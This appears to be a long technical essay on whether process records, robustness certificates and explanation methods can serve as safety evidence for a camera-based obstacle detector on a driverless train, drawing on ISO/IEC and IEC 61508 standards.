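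To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, a supplier must carry out every process, activity and task in the standard, or justify and document each omission. But most of its advice on AI consists of points that organisations "should consider". An assessor can check that the supplier chose a metric and a range of conditions, but has no grounds in the standard for rejecting 90% as too low. Conformity therefore concerns how the supplier works, as does the quality management system that EU law requires of some AI suppliers. Conformity could support a process certificate, but not a product certificate for the detector.

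### Where the two life cycles do not match

Every technical process in ISO/IEC 5338 appears in Annex D, but one phase of IEC 61508, phase 11, has no row. Phase 11 covers other risk reduction measures, which for the train include the fence. The AI life cycle has no process for building a fence, although the fence affects how often the detector has to act. Annex D also has no row for the independent functional safety assessment, which a certificate depends on, because IEC 61508-1 treats it in a separate clause rather than as a phase.

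Some of the matches are weak. Annex D pairs the hazard and risk analysis of IEC 61508 with the risk management process of ISO/IEC 5338. For this process, ISO/IEC 5338 refers to a standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which also covers late deliveries and lawsuits. Only the IEC 61508 analysis requires the supplier to start from hazardous events such as a collision.

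Data engineering appears only under software design and development, by which point the safety requirements are already complete. Yet in TR 5469 the training data takes the place of a specification, so decisions about the images belong with the requirements too. Continuous validation appears only under system safety validation, which under IEC 61508 comes before the train enters service, and not under operation or modification. A supplier who followed the table literally would have no safety phase in which to notice that conditions had changed.

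### What the data standards ask for

AI data engineering covers acquiring, labelling, checking, documenting and preparing data. ISO/IEC 5338 calls for labellers who know the subject and, depending on the risk, a review of their work. With records of each image's origin and processing, the supplier can trace a fault in service back to a batch of images and find every product version that used a bad batch.

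The standard also advises taking test data from a different source than the training data. Its example is a network that appeared to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because all the wolf pictures were taken in winter. The detector's supplier could easily make the same mistake, since few real recordings show people in front of a moving train and the supplier would have to stage the scenes with its own staff. If they all wore orange vests, the network might learn to detect vests, and test images from the same recording days would not reveal the error.

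One recommendation is that training data should preferably have the same balance as the data in service, with attention to edge cases. This suits the detector badly unless the supplier interprets it carefully, because people are on the track so rarely that a representative sample of a year's footage would contain almost none of them.

For data quality, ISO/IEC 5338 refers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers terminology, quality measures, management requirements and a process framework. ISO/IEC 8183, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023), defines the stages of data processing from acquisition to decommissioning and the actions in each. It applies to any organisation that uses data for AI and does not specify tools. These documents help a railway supplier decide what to measure and record, but the supplier has to derive the acceptable values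 from its own hazard analysis.

Even so, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that automotive standards on AI safety paid less attention to data and the life cycle than the general AI standards did.

### Failure analysis of a training process

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to go through the parts of a machine and ask how each could fail and what would follow. A process FMEA does this for the steps of a production process. ISO/IEC suggest applying it to training, to find sources of bias and other limitations before deployment. They list the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connection between the two life cycles as places to look, but they give no worked row. For the train detector, one row could contain these entries:

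| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Labelling the training images |
| Failure mode | Labellers mark people half hidden behind a mast as background |
| Cause | The labelling rules do not mention partly hidden people |
| Effect on the network | It learns to ignore people who are only partly visible |
| Effect on the train | It does not brake when someone steps out from behind a mast |
| Detection | A second person relabels 10% of the images; a separate test set contains only partly hidden people |
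| Action | Add a rule, correct the labels, retrain and repeat all tests |

Suppose 10,000 training images show partly hidden people, and the second person finds 30 wrong labels in a sample of 1,000. About 300 of the 10,000 labels are then wrong. In a conventional production process, an engineer can often calculate how a flaw of a given size affects the product, but nobody can calculate whether 300 wrong labels are enough to make the network ignore people behind masts. The supplier can only find out by testing, and the row is valuable because it leads the supplier to do so.

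### The operational design domain

The ODD defines what "representative data" should represent. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that a German specification for rail, DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025), defines the ODD as the operational domain in which a given AI system, or a feature of it, is specifically designed to function. One of the ten purposes the specification lists for the ODD is limit detection, working out what sensors or data the system needs to detect that it has left its intended conditions.

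For example, a model from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, looks for welding defects in images. Experts defined its operational design domain (ODD) by setting limits for the image's brightness, its rotation (from -30° to +30°) and the displacement of the workpiece (up to 5 millimetres). Developers could divide the rotation into six bands of 10° and the displacement into five bands of 1 millimetre. This would give 30 combinations, and a short program could count the images in each. If one is empty, the data do not represent the whole ODD, and the supplier and the assessor have no grounds to dispute this. In service, software can use the same limits to reject images, such as one rotated by 35°.

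The train's ODD also needs measurable limits, because "no dense fog" can't be checked. At 80 km/h the detector has to recognise a person at about 270 metres, so the ODD could require visibility of at least 300 metres at that speed. At 40 km/h the train needs only about 73 metres to stop, including one second of processing, so visibility of 100 metres might be enough. Software can measure a weld's rotation from the image itself, but the train may need a separate instrument to measure visibility.

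An operational design domain (ODD) contains only the conditions that someone thought to list. The person in a grey coat at dusk is well within the ODD, but counting images by light and weather would not reveal the weakness unless clothing was also a parameter. The supplier therefore still has to use the hazard analysis to work out what the data must contain.

### Drift, retraining and learning in use

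Drift changes the conditions that a product certificate covers, but not the model's weights. New lamps along the line cause data drift because they change the images. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. ISO/IEC give the example of a sensor that keeps workers at a safe distance from a machine. If the machine then runs faster, the old distance is too short. On the railway, raising the speed limit to 100 km/h would increase the necessary detection distance from about 270 to about 415 metres.

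The new speed limit would take the train outside its ODD, so the certificate would clearly no longer apply. Drift inside the ODD is harder to notice. After the change of lamps, the train still runs at night and in the rain, as the certificate permits, but the old test results may no longer reflect the detector's performance. For this reason, ISO/IEC 5338 applies continuous validation even to systems that do not keep learning.

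Ullrich and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection, a useful technique that compares data in service with the training data. It can show that the images have changed without anyone having to label them. Checking whether the detector still recognises people is harder because so few appear on the track, so the operator would have to stage tests from time to time.

Retraining changes a model's weights, and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that even fine-tuning makes all earlier proofs and validation obsolete. This is true of evidence about the network's behaviour, but some of the other evidence remains valid.

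| Evidence | After retraining for the same ODD | After conditions change, with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Remains valid | Needs a review |
| Tests of the brake controller | Remain valid if the network's output keeps its format and timing | Remain valid within the controller's own limits |
| Labels on existing images | Remain valid | Remain valid, but the images may no longer be representative |
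| Test images | Reusable if nobody used them to train or select the new network | Need additions from the new conditions |
| Test results for the network | Needed again in full | Needed again for the new conditions |
| Record of safe service | Applies to the old weights | Applies to the old conditions |

The network needs to be fully retested because added data can disturb what it had already learned. Suppose the old network misses 300 people in 10,000 test images and the new one misses 200. The new network may have found 250 of the people the old one missed and missed 150 that the old one found. If most of those 150 are crouching, the better average hides a new hazard. ISO/IEC therefore call for regression validation, which repeats earlier checks after each round of development.

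If the railway also wants to run in snow, the supplier has to change the ODD as well as the network. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe this as slow and costly, and hope that standardised ODDs will reduce the work.

A detector that kept learning while in use on a train would need new test results after every change to its weights. If the detectors on 20 trains learned separately, the operator would soon have 20 different detectors, none of them the certified one. In their comments on IEC 61508-3, ISO/IEC distinguish this continuous learning from regular updates, which go through a managed process. Only regular updates give an assessor a fixed version to examine.

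### What continuous retraining would need

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the managed cycle of training, releasing and monitoring a model. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues outlined a safe version for railways, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe as a software infrastructure that continuously assesses an AI system in service without human intervention. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues developed the idea in their own 2026 proposal, which uses the ODD to find unsuitable inputs and to show when the model needs an update. Engineers use explanations of the model's outputs to understand the model. They present such an environment as a necessity for railways, not as a system already in service.

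Automatic checks are plausible for monitoring, but approving a new detector for a safety function requires more. For the train, a safe process would need at least these elements:

- Version control for data as well as code, so that the supplier can reconstruct exactly which images produced which weights.
- Acceptance criteria for each hazardous scenario, which the supplier fixes before training. A gain at night could then not compensate for a loss with crouching people.
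- Fresh test images for each round. A supplier who repeatedly picks the best of several networks on the same images gradually fits the detector to the test.
- Safe installation, including a way to recognise a failed update and return to the previous version. ISO/IEC advise planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.
- An agreement with the assessor on which changes the process covers. More images from the same ODD might qualify, while an extension to snow would need a new assessment.

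With such an agreement, the certificate would cover the weights and a procedure for replacing them. The certificate would be only as reliable as the tests in that procedure.

### Does a good process still count as evidence?

In conventional software, a good process is evidence against systematic failures because each step produces something that reviewers can check against the step before. In machine learning, reviewers can check the labels, the coverage of the ODD and the separation of the test data, but they cannot tell from the weights what the network learned from its training data.

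ISO/IEC accept that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. They still judge the model mainly by how its developers built it, because analysing the model itself is generally harder.

The link between process and behaviour is also imperfect in conventional software. Two teams that faithfully follow IEC 61508-3 will write programs with different bugs, but their records include a review of the program that goes into service. But two networks that differ only in the order of their training images have identical records of data collection and labelling. Only tests on each finished network can distinguish them, which is why AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments for machine learning, includes verification of the trained model.

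Process evidence therefore gives an assessor much stronger grounds for rejecting a detector than for approving it. If the data contain no people lying on the track, the assessor has good reason to refuse the certificate, since a network cannot be expected to learn what its data omit. A sound process removes such known causes of failure. It also makes the test results credible, for example by keeping test images out of the training data, where they could inflate the score, but it does not show that the network recognises people.

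A supplier could measure how closely its process determines a network's behaviour by training ten networks in the same way from different random starting weights and comparing which people each misses. If all ten performed alike in every hazardous scenario, the assessor could rely more on the process when assessing the next retrained version. If they differed widely, the assessor would have to rely almost entirely on tests of the one network that will run on the train.

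## Can robustness assessments count as safety evidence?

An assessor cannot tell from a sound process what a particular network has learned, so the finished network also has to be examined. Robustness assessments change the input, for instance by adding noise to an image, and check whether the output stays the same. Some produce a mathematical proof, which ordinary tests cannot do. The value of such a proof for the train detector depends on what it covers.

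### Requirements in the ISO/IEC 24029 series

The AI committee deals with robustness in a series numbered ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report without requirements. It calls an AI system robust if its performance holds up "under any circumstances", and it sorts the methods of assessment into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure performance on data sets and compare it with a threshold. The supplier of the train detector could compare the share of people it misses in dry weather with the share it misses in rain.
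- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, such as a field trial with dummies on a test track.

The assessor states the robustness goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the detector has met the goals. ISO/IEC warn against vague goals such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data. But their example of a well-defined goal only adds that the inputs come from the same domain and that the metrics come from a list. It contains no number, so two assessors could apply it to the same detector and reach opposite verdicts. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) similarly found that the committee's reports gave an overview of possible directions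 but no detailed specifications or risk levels.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), goes further because it is an International Standard with requirements. It covers formal methods. The developer describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement in mathematical terms and runs a tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The requirement can concern four properties. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity measures how far the output moves. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence. Reachability concerns whether a whole system under the network's control can get into certain states, such as a collision.

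A stability criterion must state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. An assessor can therefore send back a report that calls a network "robust" without specifying what it is robust to. But the supplier chooses the size of the input set, and the criterion is not linked to a safety integrity level (SIL).

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC had closed the vote on it by 28 April 2026 and list it as under development. In May 2024, they also received a proposal for a Part 5 that would extend the methodology to other kinds of AI algorithm. Part 3's draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would require suppliers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. Suppliers would also have to test each perturbation separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. For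 the train, that would mean testing rain, dusk, and rain at dusk.

Under one rule in the draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold when conditions change. A detector that misses 30% of people in dry weather and 31% in rain drops by only one percentage point, so it could pass as robust to rain even though it should not be used on trains. A broken detector that reported a clear track for every image would show no drop. The supplier therefore needs a limit on the miss rate in each condition, as well as a limit on the drop.

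### What a local certificate states

The strongest result of a robustness assessment is a certificate, which in this context is a mathematical statement about a network and has nothing to do with the certificates that certification bodies issue. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the usual definition. If x is an input, f(x) the network's answer and c a positive number, then c is a certificate for x when

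‖δ‖ < c implies f(x + δ) = f(x), for every perturbation δ.

The double bars stand for the size of the perturbation. One common measure is the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value of every pixel. Another is the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single colour value. The choice matters because a faint change across the whole image is small in the maximum norm but can be large in the Euclidean norm.

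This certificate is local. It holds only around one image and, as ISO/IEC point out, does not extend to other samples in the data set. A global property holds for all possible inputs but is harder to specify. For simplicity, the train detector here has only two answers, "obstacle" and "clear".

### Exact search and bound propagation

Most current networks consist of linear arithmetic and simple switching units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged (on) and replaces a negative one with zero (off). Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to check.

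A toy network with an input x between 0 and 1 shows how a proof works. One ReLU receives x − 0.5, another receives 0.5 − x, and the final score is 1 minus the sum of their outputs. The network classifies the input as "obstacle" if the score exceeds 0.2, and the task is to prove that it does this for every x in the range.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, searches for a counterexample, an x with a score of 0.2 or less. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit is off and the score is 1.5 − x. If x is at most 0.5, the first unit is off and the score is 0.5 + x. The score never falls below 0.5 in either case, so there is no counterexample and the property holds. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex makes this manageable by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to, but in the worst case the work still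 grows exponentially.

Bound propagation avoids most of the splitting. It calculates limits for each unit and passes them forward through the network. In the toy network, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 0. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 0.5 at once, which cannot happen. Better methods use limits that vary linearly with the input. The first unit's output never exceeds 0.5x, and the second's never exceeds 0.5 − 0.5x. Their sum therefore never exceeds 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5, which proves the property without splitting.

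CROWN, one of the methods ISO/IEC list, works with sloping limits of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced its successor, β-CROWN, in 2021. It runs on graphics processors and adds case splits when the limits alone are too loose. To find a certificate for an image, the supplier runs such a tool with larger and larger perturbations until the proof fails. The proof can fail even when the network withstands the perturbation, because the limits may be too loose.

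A network's size alone no longer prevents these tools from producing a proof. As early as 2022, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties in that benchmark covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values of an image. The difficulty depends at least as much on how many inputs may vary, how far they may move, and how many units could be either on or off as a result. It also depends on the architecture, and ISO/IEC single out the self-attention layers of transformers as the hardest part to verify.

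### Lipschitz networks

A supplier can also design the network so that robustness certificates take very little computation to produce. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the network's K is small, a small perturbation can change its scores only slightly, so the top-scoring answer stays the same if it leads the next one by a clear margin.

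Suppose the network calculates one score for "obstacle" and one for "clear", and K is 1 in the Euclidean norm. The difference between the two scores can change by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation. If "obstacle" leads by 0.82, no perturbation smaller than 0.82 / √2, or about 0.58, can change the answer. The supplier needs to run the network only once to calculate this bound.

For an ordinary network, this calculation gives a certificate too small to be useful. The simplest bound on K multiplies the constants of the layers, so ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the certificate shrinks to less than 0.0006. Lipschitz networks avoid this by limiting each layer's constant during training, typically to 1. This leaves the network less freedom to fit the data, which can reduce accuracy.

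Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider these networks promising for railways and suggest pairing them with adversarial attacks, which search for a small perturbation that changes the network's answer. The certificate gives a lower limit on the network's true robustness for a given image, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. If the certificate is 0.58 and the smallest perturbation found by an attack is 0.9, the true robustness lies between those values.

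### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size or design, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most frequent answer has probability p, this vote has a certificate in the Euclidean norm of

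c = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 that number is 2.33.

The formula comes from the worst case. The noisy versions of the image form a cloud of points centred on it. If 99% of the cloud is on the "obstacle" side of a boundary, the smallest movement that can change the vote occurs when the boundary is flat, which places it 2.33 standard deviations (2.33σ) from the centre. The cloud moves with the image, so even if the image moves straight towards the boundary, "obstacle" keeps its majority until the centre reaches it. The majority vote therefore stays "obstacle" for any movement shorter than 2.33σ.

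Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the supplier estimates it from samples. If the network classifies all of 688 noisy copies as "obstacle", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also requires a lot of computation in service, since a detector that examines ten images a second would have to run its network almost 7,000 times a second.

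The certificate covers the vote, not the underlying network. If a supplier calculated certificates in the laboratory but, to save time, installed the network on the train without the vote, the certificates would not apply to the installed system.

### A brightness shift of less than one grey level

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Whether this is large depends on how many values the image has. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If every value rises by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the change is that amount times √150,528, or 388. The largest uniform shift within the radius is therefore 0.58 / 388, or about 0.0015. Cameras usually store each value as one of 256 grey levels, and on that scale the shift is about 0.4 of one level, which is too small for the camera to record.

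Other changes can be compared with the same radius:

| Change to the image | Euclidean norm | Covered by a radius of 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel changes by 140 grey levels | 0.55 | Yes |
| The whole image brightens by one grey level | 1.5 | No |
| The camera photographs the same scene again, with sensor noise of 2 grey levels in each picture | about 4.3 | No |
| A person who fills 10 by 30 pixels darkens by 50 grey levels | 5.9 | No |
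| A uniform mid-grey image loses half its brightness | 97 | No |

The certificate guarantees that no perturbation of this size, whether made by an attacker or arising by chance, can change the answer. Tests cannot replace this guarantee because there are far too many possible perturbations to try. But the certificate does not cover dusk. Merely halving the brightness changes the image by more than a hundred times the certified amount, and real dusk also brings longer shadows, lit lamps and more camera noise. Nor does the certificate cover rain, which adds streaks and drops in front of the scene and reflections on the rails, or the person in the grey coat, whose image is entirely different from that of the person in an orange vest.

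The row on sensor noise needs a qualification. Two photographs of an unchanged scene can lie outside each other's certificates, yet the vote would very probably be the same for both. With σ = 0.25, the network tolerates random noise with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, far stronger than a good sensor's noise, judging by its high share of correct answers under noise. The certificate itself covers only much smaller perturbations, but these may take any form.

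Testing more noisy copies does not remove the limitation. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95, still too small to cover a shift of one grey level. A larger σ would increase the radius if p stayed the same, but the network would have to recognise a person at 270 metres through even heavier noise.

### From a certificate to a failure rate

A SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the supplier has certified 10,000 test images of people on the track and wants to use them as evidence that the system meets this limit. The argument needs several premises that no certificate provides.

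A certificate can count as safety evidence only if the network's answer is correct. By definition, it compares the network's answer on a perturbed image with its answer on the original image, not with the truth. If the detector reports a clear track when a person is standing on it, the certificate for that image proves that the detector will keep reporting a clear track under every small perturbation. ISO/IEC acknowledge that a stable system may fail to be robust, since its performance may be consistently poor. An easy fix for labelled test images is to count a certificate only if the answer matches the label.

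Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that a system could calculate a certificate for each prediction and, when the certificate is too low, switch to a fallback, a slower method or a human. This would catch cases in which the detector's scores are close. But there are no labels in service, so the system cannot check whether a prediction is correct. If the detector misses the person with a wide margin between the scores, the certificate is high and the train keeps going.

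The set of perturbations also has to contain the changes that happen on the line. A ball around an image is convenient for proofs, but it treats all directions alike, whereas weather and light change an image in particular ways. The supplier can choose a better set. ISO/IEC give the example of an image of a car and all images produced by rotating it by up to 5 degrees. For the train, the set could contain every uniform brightness shift of up to 25 grey levels. The largest such shift has a Euclidean norm of about 38, far outside the certified ball, but the set has only one degree of freedom, so a verifier has much less to search. The result would also apply to a change that an engineer recognises.

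Robustness to a change in the input can be proved as long as someone can write the change as a formula. Rotation and uniform changes in brightness are easy to express this way, and blur from a badly focused lens may be possible. Rain at dusk would need a simulator, and the proof would hold for the simulated rain, so the supplier would have to show separately that real rain looks like it. No formula turns an image of one person into images of every other person who might stand in the same place.

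Handling different people, postures and clothes requires generalisation, meaning good performance on new data, rather than robustness around known images. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares standards by their coverage of five weaknesses of neural networks in automated driving: generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. It lists ISO/IEC TR 24029 as covering only robustness. The draft of Part 3 goes somewhat further by including tests on data from outside the intended domain or with a different distribution, but these tests produce measurements rather than proofs.

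Finally, the certified images must represent the scenes the train meets in operation, in the right proportions. Even if all 10,000 answers are correct and stable, the result covers only those images and small changes to them. It does not measure how often the train meets other scenes, or how often the detector fails on them. Certifying 99% of the images would not establish a failure rate of 1%. The detector may be safe on the remaining images even though the verifier could not prove it, and its failures in operation may come from scenes missing from the image set.

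The draft of Part 3 includes a method called statistical reliability engineering, which estimates a probability of failure. It generates random perturbations around an input, uses special sampling to find rare failures, and compares their estimated probability with a critical value that the supplier set in advance. This probability is not a failure rate in service, because a sampling program generates the perturbations. For example, an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per perturbed image resembles the hourly limits in IEC 61508, but to convert it to failures per hour, the supplier would have to show how often each input and each perturbation occurs on the railway. Estimating a failure rate therefore still requires tests on representative scenes.

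Robustness assessments are still useful for the detector, but in a narrower role. A counterexample gives the assessor a specific systematic failure to examine. If a slight change of brightness makes the detector miss a person, the supplier has to explain or remove the fault, whatever the average accuracy. Engineers can also use the methods to compare versions of a network. They may reduce the precision of a network's arithmetic when they convert it for the train's computer, and ISO/IEC recommend a statistical check that the converted network stays within its thresholds. Like good records of the training process, a robustness assessment gives an assessor better grounds for rejecting a camera-based detector than for approving it.

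### Networks with few inputs

Much of this objection depends on the input being camera images. If a network has only a few meaningful inputs, a verifier can cover the entire range of values that occurs in service. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype replaces a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict".

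Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex. They proved, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. The proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, including combinations that no test flight would encounter. Reluplex also exposed an error by finding a counterexample to another property.

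Proofs of this kind answer several of the objections to local certificates. The property specifies which advice is wrong, so a network cannot satisfy it by giving the same wrong advice throughout the input set. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which an aviation engineer can compare with real encounters. The proof covers the whole set, so it does not depend on a representative sample. ISO/IEC also use air traffic collision avoidance as an example of a domain where developers can specify global properties, because the inputs have a meaning.

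An engineer who divides each of five inputs into ten intervals has 100,000 boxes to check. Dividing each of the 150,528 values of an image into only two intervals gives a number of boxes that is about 45,000 digits long. Verifiers do not check boxes one by one, so the number of boxes alone does not make a proof impossible. The greater obstacle is that nobody can say which boxes contain images of a person.

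Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover less than a safety function. They hold only for the specified properties, and that list can have gaps, just as a hazard analysis can. They also assume that the sensors report the correct distance and speed, and that the arithmetic on the aircraft matches the arithmetic in the proof closely enough. Good advice at each moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart over the next minute. Staying apart is a reachability property, for which ISO/IEC require a model of how the environment responds to each action. If the model leaves out a pilot who reacts late, the proof does not cover that case.

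Within these limits, the supplier of such a controller has a much stronger case for Class II in TR 5469 than the supplier of the train detector. The same would be true of a small network on the train that decided when to brake from the speed, the gradient and the distance to an obstacle. A verifier could try to prove that the network brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, for all speeds up to 80 km/h and every gradient on the line. The proof would take the distance to the obstacle as given, and on the driverless train that distance has to come from the camera.

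## Can explanations count as safety evidence?

An engineer can interpret distances and speeds but not single pixels, so the supplier of the train detector might offer the assessor an explanation of what in the image made the network report an obstacle. The network's test results are easier to believe if it reacts to the outline of a human body than if it reacts to orange vests.

### Definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 and TS 6254

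The AI committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. TR 5469, whose text also appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), repeats this definition and distinguishes explainability from transparency. A system is transparent if the people concerned can get appropriate information about its internal processes. A supplier could therefore make the detector very transparent by disclosing all its weights, without explaining any of its results.

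In September 2025 the committee published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Naming the audience is an improvement, since an assessor and a train operator need different explanations. The document covers ten groups of stakeholders and the same eight life cycle stages as ISO/IEC 5338. It also sorts methods into those that analyse behaviour from outside, those that explain a model after training (post hoc), and those that build the explanation into the model or its task.

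The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 distinguishes between a rationale and a justification, either of which can count as an explanation. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the detector triggers the brake for a worker in an orange vest. "There is a person between the rails" fully justifies the braking, even if the network reacted only to the orange. An assessor who wants to know how the detector will respond to a person in a grey coat needs the rationale. Ladkin's traceability, a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer, does not guarantee a rationale.

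Technical specifications can contain requirements, but ISO/IEC describe this one as containing approaches, methods and guidance on where they apply. The stated scope does not link any degree of explainability to a safety integrity level (SIL).

### What TR 5469 expects of explanations

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, sufficiently explainable AI would, in the long run, let engineers assure a trained model much as they assure conventional software. Engineers might also extract the knowledge from a model and rewrite it as an ordinary program. For now, ISO/IEC consider it impractical to demand a sufficient explanation from every Class II system. They suggest documenting an evaluation of the model's interpretability that covers whether its explanations are correct, complete, reproducible and understandable to the intended recipient.

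They also warn that a system's explanation of its decision can be clear and coherent but inaccurate. Heat maps of the network's internal nodes can help an auditor, especially when the network makes a decision its developers did not intend. But an explanation taken from the middle layers cannot by itself show that the system behaves safely, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it. For example, a middle layer of the detector might respond to every person in the test images, while a later layer suppresses this response whenever the background is dark.

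### Shapley values

Attribution methods give each input feature a share of the credit for an output. One family of these methods uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP is the best-known version for machine learning.

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the features can become known,

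where S contains the features that come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

Calculating v(S) requires a rule for filling in the unknown features, and two are common. The interventional rule uses values from the data, regardless of the known features. The conditional rule uses only values that occur together with those of the known features.

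Suppose a model's output equals feature 1, and feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1. Both features have a mean of 0, and both are 2 in the input to be explained.

| Known features | Expected output, interventional rule | Expected output, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the interventional rule, feature 1 adds 2 in either order and feature 2 adds nothing, so the credits are 2 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1 on average.

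The interventional credits describe the formula, while the conditional credits describe what can be inferred about the output from the data. The difference matters for the train detector. If everyone in the recordings wears an orange vest, the conditional rule divides the credit between body and vest whichever one the network uses, so it cannot expose the fault. The interventional rule can expose it, but only by running the network on combinations that never occur in the recordings, such as a body without a vest. The network's outputs then depend partly on how realistic the artificial images are.

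Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model when its features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels in camera images nearly always are. The exact calculation also takes too long for images. Their example, a model of whether passengers choose an express or a local train, has nine features and therefore 2⁹ = 512 sets of features. An image divided into 100 patches has about 10³⁰ sets, so the software has to estimate each patch's credit from a sample of them.

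### Gradient-based heat maps

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass. A heat map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

This is fast, but it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score equals the value x of one feature but is capped at 1, and x is 2. The gradient is zero, even though the feature produced the whole score. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplying the average by the total change in the feature. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 attributes the full score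 of 1 to the feature.

The result depends on the reference, which is usually a black image. A pixel that is also black in the photograph matches the reference, so it gets no credit. A person in black clothes would hardly appear on the map, even if the network recognised them by those clothes.

Grad-CAM, another common method, works with a late layer of the network whose units record where certain patterns occur. It weights each pattern by its average gradient and adds the weighted patterns together to form a map. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce such a map for a classifier that recognised a train mainly by its bogie, the frame that holds the wheels. The maps are coarse. If the layer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A distant person who fills 10 by 30 pixels fits into one cell, so the map cannot show whether the network reacted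 to the person or to the mast beside them.

### Tests of whether explanations match the model

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, but some other methods produced nearly the same maps as before. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, summarizes this finding as insensitivity to a model's parameters or labels. It also describes a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Without retraining, a network might fail simply because it had never processed images with missing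 pixels. Several methods identified important pixels about as well as a random ranking did.

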